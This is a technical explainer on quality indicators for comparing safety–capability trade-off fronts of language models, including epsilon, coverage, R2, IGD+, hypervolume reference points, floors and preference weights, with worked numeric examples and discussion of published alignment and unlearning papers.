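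In the example fronts, A's closest match to (0.75, 0.69) is (0.80, 0.66), which is 0.03 short on capability. The same model is A's closest match to (0.88, 0.66), where it is 0.08 short on safety. ε(A, B) is the larger shortfall, 0.08. In the other direction, B is 0.01 short of (0.60, 0.70) on capability, fully matches (0.80, 0.66), and is 0.07 short of (0.95, 0.50) on safety, so ε(B, A) is 0.07.

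The signs of the two numbers show how the fronts compare. X is better than Y exactly when ε(X, Y) is zero or negative and ε(Y, X) is positive. If ε(X, Y) is negative, X strictly dominates Y. If both numbers are zero, the fronts are identical, and if both are positive, as here, the fronts are incomparable.

The sizes of ε(A, B) and ε(B, A) depend on the scales of the axes. If the developer stretches the capability axis by a factor of five, ε(A, B) rises from 0.08 to 0.15 while ε(B, A) stays at 0.07. The signs do not change, so the verdict on dominance stays the same. Another version uses ratios instead of differences. Zitzler and colleagues recommend both versions for general claims because they identify the relation between the fronts, have a clear meaning and take little computation. Their obvious weakness is that a single badly matched model determines the result, however well the rest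 of the front does.

Coverage, written C(X, Y), is a simpler measure that gives the fraction of Y's points that X weakly dominates. B covers one of A's three points and A covers none of B's, so C(B, A) is 1/3 and C(A, B) is 0. X is better than Y exactly when C(X, Y) is 1 and C(Y, X) is less than 1. Stretching an axis doesn't change coverage.

Unlike epsilon, coverage doesn't measure the size of an advantage. X covers all of Y whether it is ahead by 0.001 or by 0.3. Values between 0 and 1 are also hard to interpret, because they depend on which knob settings the developer chose. If method A had one more model at (0.81, 0.655), its front would gain a point without losing any. But B dominates the new model, so B's coverage of A would rise from 1/3 to 1/2, making A look worse.

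### Averaging over preferences

The R2 indicator approaches the problem from the developer's side. Suppose a developer gives safety a weight w between 0 and 1, gives capability the rest, and picks the model with the highest weighted average. A front is valuable to this developer if its best model under those weights is good. R2 averages that value over many possible weights:

R2(Y) = average over w of max over (s, c) in Y of [w·s + (1 − w)·c].

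When safety and capability are weighted equally, the best model in A is (0.80, 0.66) with a value of 0.73, and the best in B is (0.88, 0.66) with a value of 0.77. A developer who cares only about safety gets 0.95 from A and 0.88 from B, and one who cares only about capability gets 0.70 from A and 0.69 from B. A's best value is higher when the weight on safety is below about 0.06 or above about 0.70, and B's is higher in between.

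If all weights are equally likely, B has a slightly higher R2 than A, 0.773 against 0.770. If the weight on safety is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 1, A scores higher, 0.838 against 0.825. The fronts are the same in both cases, so the ranking changes only because of the assumption about who will use them. An advantage of R2 is that it makes this assumption explicit.

Under the linear utility used here, a model that lies below the straight line between two others is never the best choice, so it adds nothing to the score. This is reasonable if a developer can mix those two models. If mixing is unacceptable, for instance because safety is measured by the worst case, the model below the line may be useful and the score should count it.

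The usual version of R2 can count such models because it uses the Chebyshev utility instead. This utility multiplies a model's shortfall from an ideal point on each objective by that objective's weight, and keeps the larger result. With an ideal point of (1, 1) and equal weights, the best model in A has a weighted shortfall of 0.17 and the best in B has 0.155, so B wins here too.

Other indicators also have built-in preferences, though these are harder to see. Tu, Kantas and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-objective optimisation via the R2 utilities*, show that hypervolume is also an average of best utilities, with its own utility function, and that a widely used distance measure can be rewritten as such an average. They also prove that adding a point never lowers this kind of average. Replacing the plot with one of these scores therefore doesn't remove the advantage of a method that had more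 attempts.

Korogi and Tanabe (2025), in *Analyzing the Landscape of the Indicator-based Subset Selection Problem*, show these preferences on a large scale. They took about 50 points from an ideal front with three objectives, formed all of the roughly two million possible subsets of five, and ranked the subsets by seven indicators. They repeated this for seven front shapes. All but three of the correlations between the rankings were positive, but their strength varied greatly with the pair of indicators and the shape of the front. No subset is better than another in the dominance sense, because no point dominates another and all the subsets are the same size, so the rankings reflect only the indicators' preferences.

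### Distance to an ideal front

A third approach measures how far a front is from the best one possible. Inverted generational distance (IGD) starts from a list R of points on the ideal front. For each ideal point, it takes the straight-line distance to the nearest model, and it averages these distances:

IGD(Y) = (1/|R|) · sum over r in R of min over y in Y of ‖r − y‖.

A lower IGD is better. A front has a low IGD only if it comes close to every part of the ideal front, so the score reflects both quality and range.

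The ideal front is rarely known, so the common workaround is to pool the points of all the compared methods and keep those that no other point dominates. *HEMO* (2026) and *Multi-Objective Infeasibility Diagnosis for Routing Problems Using Large Language Models* (2025), both on optimization problems, do this. For A and B, the pooled front has four points, all five models except (0.80, 0.66). A's IGD is then 0.035 and B's is 0.081, which favors A by a wide margin.

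Much of the margin arises because IGD counts safety beyond an ideal point as an error. B's nearest model to the ideal point (0.60, 0.70) is (0.75, 0.69), at a distance of 0.15, nearly all of it because B's model is safer. IGD can even rank a worse model first. With the same four ideal points, a single model at (0.78, 0.60) has an IGD of 0.154, while a model at (0.88, 0.60), which is equally capable and much safer, has a higher (worse) IGD of 0.159.

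IGD+ corrects this by counting only shortfalls. It replaces the distance with

√(max(r₁ − y₁, 0)² + max(r₂ − y₂, 0)²),

so a model pays no penalty for exceeding an ideal point on one objective. The order of the two single models then comes out right, with 0.119 for the less safe one and 0.080 for the safer one. The order of the fronts reverses too, since A now scores 0.028 and B scores 0.020.

Even with the correction, the score still depends on the pooled front. Suppose a third method adds two very safe models, (0.96, 0.48) and (0.97, 0.45). Both join the pooled front, which now has six points, half of them at the safe end. A's IGD+ becomes 0.023 and B's becomes 0.042, so A is ahead again although neither method's front has changed. A pooled front also cannot show how much room for improvement remains, because the best method will be close to it even if all the methods are weak. Li and colleagues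 consider IGD poorly suited to problems whose ideal front is unavailable, and that includes nearly every trade-off between safety and capability.

### Which indicators are compliant

Papers disagree about whether IGD+ is strictly or only weakly Pareto compliant. *On the Role of Search Budgets in Model-Based Software Refactoring Optimization* (2023) credits it with "strict Pareto compliance". *Fast Greedy Subset Selection from Large Candidate Solution Sets* (2021) states that it overcomes IGD's lack of compliance, without specifying to what extent. *An Analysis of Quality Indicators Using Approximated Optimal Distributions* (Tanabe and Ishibuchi, 2020) calls it weakly compliant, as do Tu and colleagues and Korogi and Tanabe.

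A small example shows that IGD+ is only weakly compliant. Suppose the ideal points are (0.60, 0.70) and (0.95, 0.50). A front with exactly these two models has an IGD+ of 0. Adding a third model at (0.88, 0.66) improves the front, but its IGD+ is still 0. A fully compliant indicator would have given the larger front a better score. A longer list of ideal points makes such ties rarer, but any finite list leaves gaps where a front can improve without changing its score.

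R2 has the same limitation as usually computed, by averaging over a finite list of weights. Tu and colleagues prove that R2 is weakly compliant whenever raising an objective never lowers the utility. Full compliance also requires the better front to have a strictly higher utility for a range of weights with nonzero probability. Linear utilities fail this condition when the only improvement lies below a line between two other models. Chebyshev utilities meet it if the weights vary continuously over the whole range and the ideal point is higher than every model on every objective.

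| Indicator | What the author must supply | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume | A reference point | Full, if every model beats the reference point on every objective |
| R2 with a finite list of weights | Weights and a utility function | Weak |
| IGD+ | An ideal front | Weak |
| Epsilon, measured against an ideal front | An ideal front | Weak |
| IGD | An ideal front | None |
| Epsilon or coverage, for a pair of fronts | Nothing further | Not a separate score; identifies exactly when one front is better |

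An author who wants to claim that one front is better can report epsilon in both directions, which avoids the question of compliance. The separate scores become useful when the fronts are incomparable. The claim then depends on preferences, which the author should state.

### An ideal front for reward and divergence

In one case, researchers can estimate the ideal front without training anything. Many alignment methods train a language model to get high ratings from a reward model, a network that rates answers, while a penalty keeps the language model close to the base model it started from. The two objectives are the average reward, where higher is better, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base model, where lower is better. For a fixed base model and reward model, each divergence has a highest average reward that any method can reach.

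The model that reaches it has a known form. It takes the base model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by e^(r/λ), where r is the answer's reward and λ is the weight of the penalty, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derived the resulting gain in average reward on a given prompt:

gain = λ · [KL(optimal ‖ base) + KL(base ‖ optimal)].

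For example, suppose the base model answers a prompt safely 60% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one. With λ = 1, safe answers get a weight of 0.6 × 2.718 = 1.631 and unsafe ones keep a weight of 0.4, so the optimal model is safe 80.3% of the time. Its divergence from the base model is 0.0945, and the divergence in the other direction is 0.1085. The two add up to 0.203, which is the gain in the rate of safe answers. No model with a divergence of 0.0945 can be safe more than 80.3% of the time on this prompt.

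The optimal model only reweights the base model's answers, so the researchers can use those answers to estimate its reward and divergence. They sample many answers per prompt, score them, and apply the weights for one value of λ, which gives one point on the ideal front. They repeat the calculation with other values of λ to trace the rest. About 1,000 answers per prompt were usually enough for a stable estimate, though small values of λ, which correspond to large divergences, needed more.

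Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared four methods against this limit on two tasks, answering harmful prompts safely with a 7-billion-parameter model and summarizing online posts with a 1-billion-parameter model. Three of the methods, DPO and the reinforcement-learning algorithms PPO and GRPO, train the model. The researchers reported the best result of a large sweep for each, and all three were well below the limit at every divergence tested. The fourth, best-of-N, samples N answers from the base model without any training and returns the one with the highest reward. It stayed on or near the limit throughout.

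The gap below the limit shows how much a training method could still gain, which comparing the methods only with each other would not show. Best-of-N is not a practical way to close the whole gap, because it needed nearly 10,000 answers per prompt at the high-divergence end. The limit is also least certain there. The researchers estimated it from 10,000 answers per prompt, and the estimate cannot exceed the highest reward among those answers. The true limit may therefore be higher than the plot suggests, and best-of-N may be further below it.

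When this front supplies the ideal points, a method's IGD+ score no longer depends on which other methods are compared. But the front applies to only one base model and one reward model, and a high reward doesn't guarantee safety if the reward model has errors. The researchers show that the loss from these errors can grow exponentially as the errors get larger and the penalty gets weaker. Divergence is also only a proxy for lost capability, since a model can move far from its base without losing accuracy on a benchmark. No comparable formula gives the ideal front for a plot of safe responses against benchmark accuracy.

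## Hypervolume and the choice of reference point

Hypervolume is the area between a front and its reference point. According to Friedrich, Neumann and Thyssen (2018), in *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point*, it is the only common indicator that is strictly Pareto-compliant. This helps to explain its popularity. But whoever compares the fronts has to choose the reference point, and for fronts A and B of the previous section, this choice determines which has the larger hypervolume.

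### Adding up rectangles

With two objectives, the dominated region is a staircase that divides into rectangles. Sort the models of a front by rising safety, and write sᵢ and cᵢ for the safety and capability of model i. If the reference point is (r₁, r₂), then

hypervolume = sum over i of (sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁) · (cᵢ − r₂), with s₀ = r₁.

Front A has models at (0.60, 0.70), (0.80, 0.66) and (0.95, 0.50), and front B at (0.75, 0.69) and (0.88, 0.66). From the reference point (0, 0), their hypervolumes are

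A: 0.60 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.66 + 0.15 × 0.50 = 0.627

B: 0.75 × 0.69 + 0.13 × 0.66 = 0.603.

From (0.50, 0.45), the rectangles are smaller and the order reverses:

A: 0.10 × 0.25 + 0.20 × 0.21 + 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.075

B: 0.25 × 0.24 + 0.13 × 0.21 = 0.087.

Both axes run from 0 to 1 here, so the hypervolume from (0, 0) equals the share of all possible goals that the front attains. It gives a goal of 5% safety and 60% capability the same weight as one of 85% safety and 60% capability. Moving the reference point up to (0.50, 0.45) removes goals with a low level on either axis, levels that every model in the example attains anyway.

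A model that doesn't exceed the reference point on every objective adds nothing to the hypervolume. The same rule applies with three objectives, where the rectangles become boxes.

### Why the order reverses

The two fronts cover mostly the same area, and only the parts that one front covers alone affect the ranking. B alone covers a region in the middle with an area of 0.0173. A's models enclose this region, so its size is the same with either reference point.

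A alone covers two strips, one at each end. The first lies above B, because A's most capable model is 0.01 more capable than B's. It runs from the reference point to a safety of 0.60. The second lies to the right of B, because A's safest model is 0.07 safer than B's. It runs from the reference point up to a capability of 0.50. Both strips get longer as the reference point moves away, and the difference between the fronts is

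hypervolume(A) − hypervolume(B) = 0.01 · (0.60 − r₁) + 0.07 · (0.50 − r₂) − 0.0173,

as long as the reference point lies below every model on both axes. From (0, 0) the strips add up to 0.041 and A wins. From (0.50, 0.45) they add up to 0.0045 and B wins. A distant reference point therefore gives more weight to the extreme models, and a near one gives more weight to the middle of the front.

The size of a lead also depends on the reference point. A leads by 4% when the reference point is (0, 0), but B leads by 17% when it is (0.50, 0.45). Friedrich and colleagues complain that hypervolumes are very hard to compare when the reference point changes, and that a single value does not show how well a front covers the possible trade-offs.

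### Hypervolume contributions

*R2-based Hypervolume Contribution Approximation* (Shang, Ishibuchi and Ni, 2018) defines a model's hypervolume contribution as the hypervolume of the full set minus the hypervolume of the set without that model. With the reference point at (0, 0), A's three models contribute 0.024, 0.032 and 0.075, in order of increasing safety. With it at (0.50, 0.45), they contribute 0.004, 0.032 and 0.0075. The middle model's contribution does not change because its neighbors bound it on both sides.

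The same calculation works for a whole method. A method's contribution is the hypervolume lost when its models are removed from the pooled models of all methods. *MoMHa* (Mukherjee and Tanjim, 2026) reports such contributions for agent harnesses, the programs around a language model that write its prompts, route its calls and read its outputs. The paper compares 15 systems on accuracy, safety and token efficiency, which is higher when the harness makes the model process less text. It calculates each system's hypervolume from 12 points, one for each language model the system ran on, and calculates the contributions separately, at an aggregate level.

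| System | What it optimizes | Hypervolume | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoMHa | Accuracy, safety and tokens together | 0.481 | 0.0098 |
| MoMHa-scalar | The same, with less detailed feedback | 0.447 | 0.0009 |
| 2-phase | Accuracy first, then tokens | 0.425 | 0 |
| APE | Prompts, for accuracy | 0.406 | 0.0014 |
| MH | The whole harness, for accuracy | 0.362 | 0 |
| DSPy | Prompts, for accuracy | 0.181 | 0.0104 |

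DSPy has the lowest hypervolume in the table but the largest contribution. It is very accurate but uses over three times as many tokens as MoMHa, and no other system is in that corner of the plot. The 2-phase system has the third-highest hypervolume but contributes nothing, because other systems cover its whole region.

A method's contribution therefore depends on how different it is from the others in the comparison as well as how good it is. Adding a near-copy of a method would push that method's contribution toward zero. Mukherjee and Tanjim treat MH's zero contribution as the clearest evidence that a system must optimize several objectives to reach the frontier. The other contributions don't fit that interpretation well, because three of the five systems in the MoMHa family also contribute nothing, although each optimizes more than accuracy, while DSPy and APE contribute something without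 optimizing safety or tokens.

### Where a fixed number of models scores best

Suppose a method can produce any model along a smooth trade-off curve, but the developer can train only a few. The hypervolume then depends on which models the developer trains. In *Theory of the Hypervolume Indicator*, Auger, Bader and colleagues (2009) studied which set of models gives the highest hypervolume.

On a straight trade-off curve, consider one model with safety x between two neighbors with safety a and b. If each unit of safety costs k units of capability, the model's contribution is a rectangle with area

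(x − a) · k · (b − x).

On a straight front, a model between two others adds the most hypervolume when it is halfway between them, so even spacing is best. On a curved front with many models, the best spacing depends only on the local slope. The area lost between neighbors is smallest if they are half as far apart in safety wherever the same gain in safety reduces capability four times as much.

The choice of knob setting can change the hypervolume by as much as the differences that papers report. Suppose a method's curve runs straight from (0.60, 0.70) to (0.90, 0.40), and the developer trains both end models and one in between. The third model adds 0.0225 to the hypervolume if it lies at (0.75, 0.55), but only 0.0125 if it lies at (0.65, 0.65). This difference of 0.010 comes entirely from the knob setting, and it is close to B's 0.013 lead over A when the reference point is (0.50, 0.45).

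The two models at the ends of the front each have a neighbor on only one side, and the reference point takes the place of the missing neighbor. If the reference point is too close to the front, the hypervolume is highest when these models are inside the ends of the range. A method that covers less of the range can then score higher than one that covers all of it.

### Rules for placing the reference point

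The table gives the hypervolumes of A and B under the common rules. The winner changes between rules, and sometimes within one.

| Rule | Reference point | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst possible scores | (0, 0) | 0.627 | 0.603 |
| Worst observed scores minus a tenth of the range | (0.565, 0.48) | 0.047 | 0.062 |
| The same, with a third method in the comparison | (0.013, 0.039) | 0.581 | 0.561 |
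| Shift based on the number of models, for three models | (0.425, 0.40) | 0.120 | 0.128 |
| The same, for two models | (0.25, 0.30) | 0.2420 | 0.2418 |
| Original model's safety, accuracy of guessing | (0.55, 0.25) | 0.142 | 0.141 |

Using the **worst possible scores** as the reference point needs no data and gives every paper on the same benchmark the same point. *Efficient Pareto Manifold Learning with Low-Rank Structure* (2024) uses 0 for accuracy for this reason. For an objective measured by a loss, which has no upper limit, it uses 0.5, close to the largest loss in the experiment. Reward model scores, which many alignment papers plot, usually have no worst value either. Even where a worst value exists, it may be so far from any useful model's score that the extremes of the front determine the result.

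The reference point can be set from the worst observed scores. Lee, Cho and Park (2026) do this in *Which Preferences to Train On?* to compare methods that align a model with several rewards at once. On each axis, they take the lowest score of any method at any preference weight and subtract a tenth of the range. Dushatskiy, Chebykin and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Objective Population Based Training*, also subtract a tenth of the range, but they take the lowest score only from the combined fronts of all algorithms and runs, which leaves out models dominated by their own front. *Multi-Objective Hierarchical Optimization with Large Language Models* (2026) pools every proposed solution for most of its benchmarks and uses a margin of 1%.

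The advantage of the rule is that every model counts. But as with a pooled ideal front, each method's score depends on the other methods in the comparison. With A and B alone, the reference point is (0.565, 0.48) and B wins by 0.062 to 0.047. Suppose the comparison also includes a third method with two models, one at (0.97, 0.10) that refuses nearly everything and one at (0.10, 0.71) that refuses almost nothing. The reference point moves to (0.013, 0.039), and A wins by 0.581 to 0.561. The third method scores only 0.111, but including it reverses the ranking of A and B.

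If the pool includes dominated models, a single failed training run can change which method has the larger hypervolume. Suppose one of B's runs collapses and produces a model at (0.30, 0.05). This model is not on B's front, but it moves the reference point to (0.235, −0.015), and A then has the larger hypervolume.

Lee, Cho and Park report hypervolumes with standard deviations over five seeds, which none of the six comparisons in the first section did. For harmlessness against helpfulness, their method scores 10.59 ± 0.22 and the best rival, Bone Soups, scores 9.48 ± 0.11, a lead several times the spread. For summary quality against faithfulness, the scores are 1.478 ± 0.111 and 1.470 ± 0.026. Lee, Cho and Park also count this as a win, but the lead of 0.008 is far smaller than the spread, and a slightly different reference point might reverse it.

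In *How to Specify a Reference Point in Hypervolume Calculation for Fair Performance Comparison*, Ishibuchi, Imada and colleagues (2018) shift the reference point from the nadir by an amount based on the number of models. The nadir is the corner formed by the worst value on each objective among the models of the ideal front. Ishibuchi and colleagues found that earlier papers had placed the reference point for one standard test problem anywhere from 0% to 100% beyond the nadir.

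One rule for placing the reference point aims to give every model in an evenly spaced front the same contribution to the hypervolume. For two objectives and μ models, it puts the point beyond the nadir by 1/(μ − 1) of the range on each axis. For five models on a straight front, that shift is a quarter of the range, and each end model contributes as much as an inner one. With the reference point at the nadir, the end models contribute nothing. With a shift of a tenth, each contributes 40% as much as an inner model, and with a shift of a half, twice as much. A quarter is also the smallest shift at which the set of five models with the highest hypervolume includes both ends of the front.

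By this rule, a shift of a tenth suits a front of 11 models, which is also the number of preference weights that Lee, Cho and Park test for two objectives. For the six weights that Tan and colleagues use, the shift would be a fifth. The rule assumes that all methods have the same number of models, but A has three and B has two, so either number is defensible. If the nadir is taken from the pooled front of A and B, B wins with the shift for three models, and A wins by 0.0002 with the shift for two.

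The placement of the reference point can matter much more with additional objectives. Ishibuchi and colleagues studied 1,001 evenly spaced points on fronts with five objectives, where their rule shifts the reference point by a tenth of the range. On one front, each extreme point is the best on one objective and the worst on the other four. When they increased the shift to half the range, each of these five points contributed 625 times as much hypervolume as an inner point. On another front, where each extreme point is the worst on one objective and the best on the other four, the factor was only 5. An alignment paper with several rewards may well have a front like the first, because a model trained on a single reward tends to do poorly on the others.

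The reference point can also be set using random solutions. In *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems*, Tang, Liang and Li (2026) did this to compare four algorithms on tasks such as planning a route with several kinds of cost. They generated random solutions, took the nadir of the best of these, and moved it a tenth of the range further out. They explain that the nadir of the pooled front fails when methods differ greatly in quality, because the best method then supplies the whole pooled front, the others fall outside the reference region, and only the best has a hypervolume above zero. *Variable Search Stepsize for Randomized Local Search in Multi-Objective Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) uses the same rule.

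The resulting point does not depend on the methods being compared, so it avoids the flaw of pooling. The approach is harder to apply to language models because a model with random weights produces gibberish, which contains no dangerous instructions and so might get a perfect score on a safety test.

The model before safety training is a more natural choice, and it works as the reference point if training should raise both objectives, as with separate rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. A method then gets credit only for models that beat the original on both.

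Using the original model as the reference point fails for the usual safety trade-off, where the original is the most capable model. If the original is 55% safe and 71% accurate, every model in A and B is less accurate, so both hypervolumes are zero. The original's safety can still be the safety coordinate, with the accuracy of random guessing, 25% on a test with four choices, as the other. With (0.55, 0.25) as the reference point, A and B have almost equal hypervolumes.

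### The scale of each axis

Changing the units of an axis does not affect the ranking, as long as the reference point is converted too. If accuracy is in percent instead of a fraction, the reference accuracy changes from 0.45 to 45, every rectangle becomes 100 times as tall, and all hypervolumes grow by the same factor.

A nonlinear change to an axis can alter the ranking because it stretches some parts of the axis more than others. This matters most when safety scores are close to 100%. Suppose one method produces a single model with safety 0.999 and capability 0.60, and another produces one with safety 0.99 and capability 0.62. With the reference point at (0.90, 0.50), the second method has the larger hypervolume, 0.0108 compared with 0.0099, even though its model fails on 10 in 1,000 requests and the first method's model fails on only 1.

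Plotting −log₁₀(1 − s) instead of the safety rate s makes such differences visible. This scale is 1 for a model that is 90% safe, 2 for 99% and 3 for 99.9%. The first model now has a hypervolume of 2 × 0.10 = 0.20 and the second has 1 × 0.12 = 0.12, so the order reverses. Log-odds, the logarithm of s/(1 − s), stretch the axis near 100% much as this scale does, but also stretch it near 0%.

Changing the scale can change the ranking even when no score is close to 100%. With the reference point at (0.50, 0.30), B has a larger hypervolume than A on the raw scale (0.144 to 0.142), but A has the larger one on the logarithmic scale (0.268 to 0.232). The dominance relation between the fronts is the same on both scales because it depends only on the order of the scores on each axis.

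The right scale depends on how failures cause harm. If every unsafe answer does the same harm, the raw rate is appropriate, because going from 60% to 61% prevents as many unsafe answers as going from 98% to 99%. If an attacker can keep trying until one request succeeds, the logarithmic scale fits better, because a failure rate ten times lower means the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts. The logarithmic scale also needs an upper limit, because a model with no failures in 500 test requests would otherwise score infinity, although its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 0.6%.

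Authors sometimes make such choices without saying so. Lee, Cho and Park measure humor by a classifier's logit, its raw output before conversion to a probability. The logit can keep rising after the classifier is nearly certain that an answer is funny, so further gains still add area. In Mukherjee and Tanjim's work, by contrast, token efficiency falls to zero at 1,632 tokens, the 95th percentile of all the token counts they measured, and stays there. Harnesses that use 2,000 and 20,000 tokens therefore both score zero on this axis. Because the limit comes from pooled results, adding a system that uses many tokens would also change the scores of all the others.

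### Fixing the point before the results

None of these rules is based on which models anyone would want to use, which the author can work out before training anything. Suppose the developer would never release a model that gives unsafe answers to more than half of the test requests, and a much smaller model that costs far less to run already reaches 45% accuracy. Nobody would then deploy a model below either limit, so (0.50, 0.45) is a sensible reference point. It stays the same even if a third method is added or a training run fails.

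When a front gains a model that falls below one of these limits, its score stays the same even though the front is now better in the dominance sense. That is acceptable if the limits are real, but the author should report how many models of each method fall outside them.

Since others may set different limits, the author should also report the ranking over a range of reference points, which takes no further training. For A and B, the formula for the difference shows that B has the larger hypervolume whenever the capability limit is above 34%, and A does whenever it is below 25%. In between, the ranking depends on the safety limit. For more complicated fronts, the author can compute the hypervolumes on a grid of reference points and shade the region where each method has the larger one. If the coordinates of every model are public, readers can do the same with their own limits.

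## Comparing only the trade-offs that matter for the decision

A developer releases only one model from a front and usually has a minimum level of safety or capability in mind. When the reference point is distant, most of a front's hypervolume can come from levels below that minimum. With the reference point at (0, 0), for example, goals with less than 50% capability contribute 0.475 of front A's hypervolume of 0.627. At least three quarters of that hypervolume is therefore irrelevant to a developer who needs 65% capability.

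Researchers who publish a training method don't know who will use it. One reader may be building a tutor for children and accept a large loss of capability, while another may be building a coding assistant and accept almost none. A comparison made for one of them can mislead the other. Researchers who set the minimum acceptable capability after seeing the results can also choose a level at which the new method wins.

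One number, such as the highest safety available at the required capability, is enough for a comparison that serves a single decision, but a comparison for unknown users needs the whole front or an average over stated preferences. Most papers fall between these cases because researchers can rule out some preferences without knowing the exact ones. They can use this partial knowledge by setting minimum scores, choosing a region of interest on the front, or specifying a distribution over the weights given to safety and capability.

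### Floors

A floor is a minimum level on one objective. The developer discards every model below it and chooses the remaining model that is best on the other objective. The table shows this selection for the same two fronts as before, A = {(0.60, 0.70), (0.80, 0.66), (0.95, 0.50)} and B = {(0.75, 0.69), (0.88, 0.66)}.

| Floor | Best available from A | Best available from B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability at least 0.45 | Safety 0.95 | Safety 0.88 |
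| Capability at least 0.65 | Safety 0.80 | Safety 0.88 |
| Capability at least 0.68 | Safety 0.60 | Safety 0.75 |
| Safety at least 0.70 | Capability 0.66 | Capability 0.69 |
| Safety at least 0.78 | Capability 0.66 | Capability 0.66 |
| Safety at least 0.90 | Capability 0.50 | Nothing |

B is ahead for capability floors above 0.50 and up to 0.69. A is ahead for lower floors and for those between 0.69 and 0.70, where no model from B meets the floor.

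If X offers at least as much safety as Y at every capability floor, X weakly dominates Y. Averaging the best available safety over all capability floors from 0 to 1, with zero for floors that no model meets, gives the hypervolume from (0, 0). Hypervolume is therefore a sensible summary for someone who considers all floors equally likely. If only floors between 0.60 and 0.70 are plausible, the average is 0.72 for A and 0.753 for B, which reverses their order by hypervolume.

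The weakness of a floor is that a small change in it can exclude a model. B's safest model reaches 0.88, so a safety floor of 0.88 keeps it and a floor of 0.90 removes it. On a test of 500 requests, those floors differ by 10 answers. A model that barely meets the capability floor also counts as much as one that exceeds it by ten points.

### Regions of interest

A developer can also name a goal, such as 78% safety with 60% capability, and compare only the parts of the fronts near it. Tanabe and Li (2023), in *Quality Indicators for Preference-based Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization Using a Reference Point*, reviewed 14 indicators that build in such a goal. They found three definitions of the region of interest:

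- The ideal point closest to the goal in straight-line distance, plus all ideal points within a chosen radius of it.
- The ideal point whose largest shortfall from the goal is smallest, plus all ideal points within a chosen radius of it.
- All ideal points that dominate the goal or, if the goal is out of reach, all those that the goal dominates.

These definitions often roughly agree, but they can disagree when the goal is unrealistic. For example, a developer might ask for more safety than the safest model has and more capability than the most capable one has. If the front sags below the straight line between its ends, the two ends can be the points closest to the goal, while the point that minimizes the larger of the two shortfalls is in the middle. The region based on dominance is then the whole front, so setting the goal doesn't narrow the comparison.

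One of the 14 indicators is an ordinary hypervolume with the reference point moved to the goal, if the goal is achievable. With the goal at (0.78, 0.60), A scores 0.0012 and B scores 0.0060. A's safest model adds nothing because its capability is 0.50, below the goal's 0.60. With the goal at (0.90, 0.45), A scores 0.0025 and B scores zero. B would score zero whether its safest model had a safety score of 0.88, as it does, or 0.30, because the indicator doesn't measure how far a model falls short of the goal.

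Tanabe and Li also ran six preference-based search algorithms 31 times each on a standard test problem and ranked them by every indicator. One algorithm came first on nine indicators and last on another, while a different algorithm came first on one and last on five. Much of this disagreement arises because the algorithms target different regions and the indicators give higher ratings to different regions, though some indicators also don't measure how well a front covers its region. An author who restricts a comparison to one region should therefore define that region before choosing the indicator.

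### Preference weights

A developer who cannot name a floor or a goal may still have a rough exchange rate between safety and capability. If safety has weight w and capability has weight 1 − w, one point of safety is worth w/(1 − w) points of capability. The R2 indicator averages over a distribution of such weights, which an author can narrow to exclude implausible exchange rates.

Sometimes the distribution is unnecessary. In the earlier R2 example, B had the better model for every weight between about 0.06 and 0.70. A is therefore better only for a developer who values a point of safety at more than about 2.3 points of capability, or at less than a fifteenth of a point. If all plausible users value a point of safety at between half a point and two points of capability, B is better for each of them, and an average would hide this.

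The exchange rate between safety and capability scores depends on the tests, because a point on a hard benchmark may mean more than a point on an easy one. Weighting the scores also allows a large enough gain in capability to offset any loss of safety. With equal weights, a model that scores 0.40 on safety and 0.95 on capability beats one that scores 0.80 and 0.54, although many developers would never release the first model. Developers can avoid this by excluding models below a minimum safety score before applying the weights.

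### What thresholds do to published rankings

Some unlearning papers already compare methods only above a retention threshold and vary the threshold to test whether the ranking holds. In *RULE*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) use reinforcement learning to teach a model to refuse questions about a person it should forget, such as Stephen King, while still answering similar questions about others, such as J.K. Rowling. They discard all points below the threshold and measure the area under each method's remaining front. They start the threshold at 0.4, because they consider a model below that level to have collapsed, and raise it to 0.7. RULE has the largest area at every threshold. The areas for gradient ascent and SimNPO fall to zero once the threshold reaches 0.6.

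The zeros seem inconsistent with the paper's main results, where both methods produce final models with retention above 0.75. They may occur because an area measured between points is zero when only one point is left. If so, a zero is weak evidence of how good that point is.

The range of thresholds matters too. The next table applies retention floors to the final 8-billion-parameter models in the main results. Remaining knowledge is the score on questions about the forgotten person, so lower is better. The original model scores 76.9 on remaining knowledge and 87.6 on retention.

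| Retention floor | Best final model | Remaining knowledge | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | RULE, trained with Reinforce++ | 22.6 | 64.2 |
| 70 | RULE, trained with PPO | 27.4 | 73.9 |
| 75 | SimNPO | 40.1 | 76.5 |
| 80 | Gradient ascent with retain data | 68.8 | 81.4 |

None of the fully trained RULE models reaches a retention of 75, so RULE's lead ends just above the highest threshold that Zhang and colleagues tested. An earlier RULE checkpoint might still pass a higher threshold. But a developer who can accept losing only a tenth of the original retention needs a threshold of about 79, and can't conclude from the thresholds tested that RULE is the best choice.

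*Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (Khan, Sarwar and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a cap on perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text it should retain. A value of 1 is perfect, and 10 means the model gives the correct next token a probability of about one in ten on average. The paper's method, GraphSU, also unlearns training examples related to those in the deletion request. The forgetting objective is leakage, the share of test prompts that still draw out the deleted content.

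When GPT-2 Medium has to forget complete answers from TOFU, the rival method GRU leaks less than GraphSU, 38% against 47%. But GRU's perplexity is 79, compared with 3.3 for GraphSU, so the perplexity cap of 10 excludes it. Khan and colleagues call the cap a practical guardrail rather than a universal cutoff. They also list the undominated models with no cap applied, and report that GraphSU has the lowest leakage at every cap from 5 to 50.

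This wide range of caps makes the result more convincing than a single cap would, but a stricter cap could change it. When the model must forget everything about a person, GraphSU's perplexity is 4.94, just under the lowest cap tested. A cap of 4.5 would exclude GraphSU, and the best remaining method leaks 96%, compared with GraphSU's 55%, so a developer that strict would have no useful method to choose from.

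### A floor that depends on the size of the test

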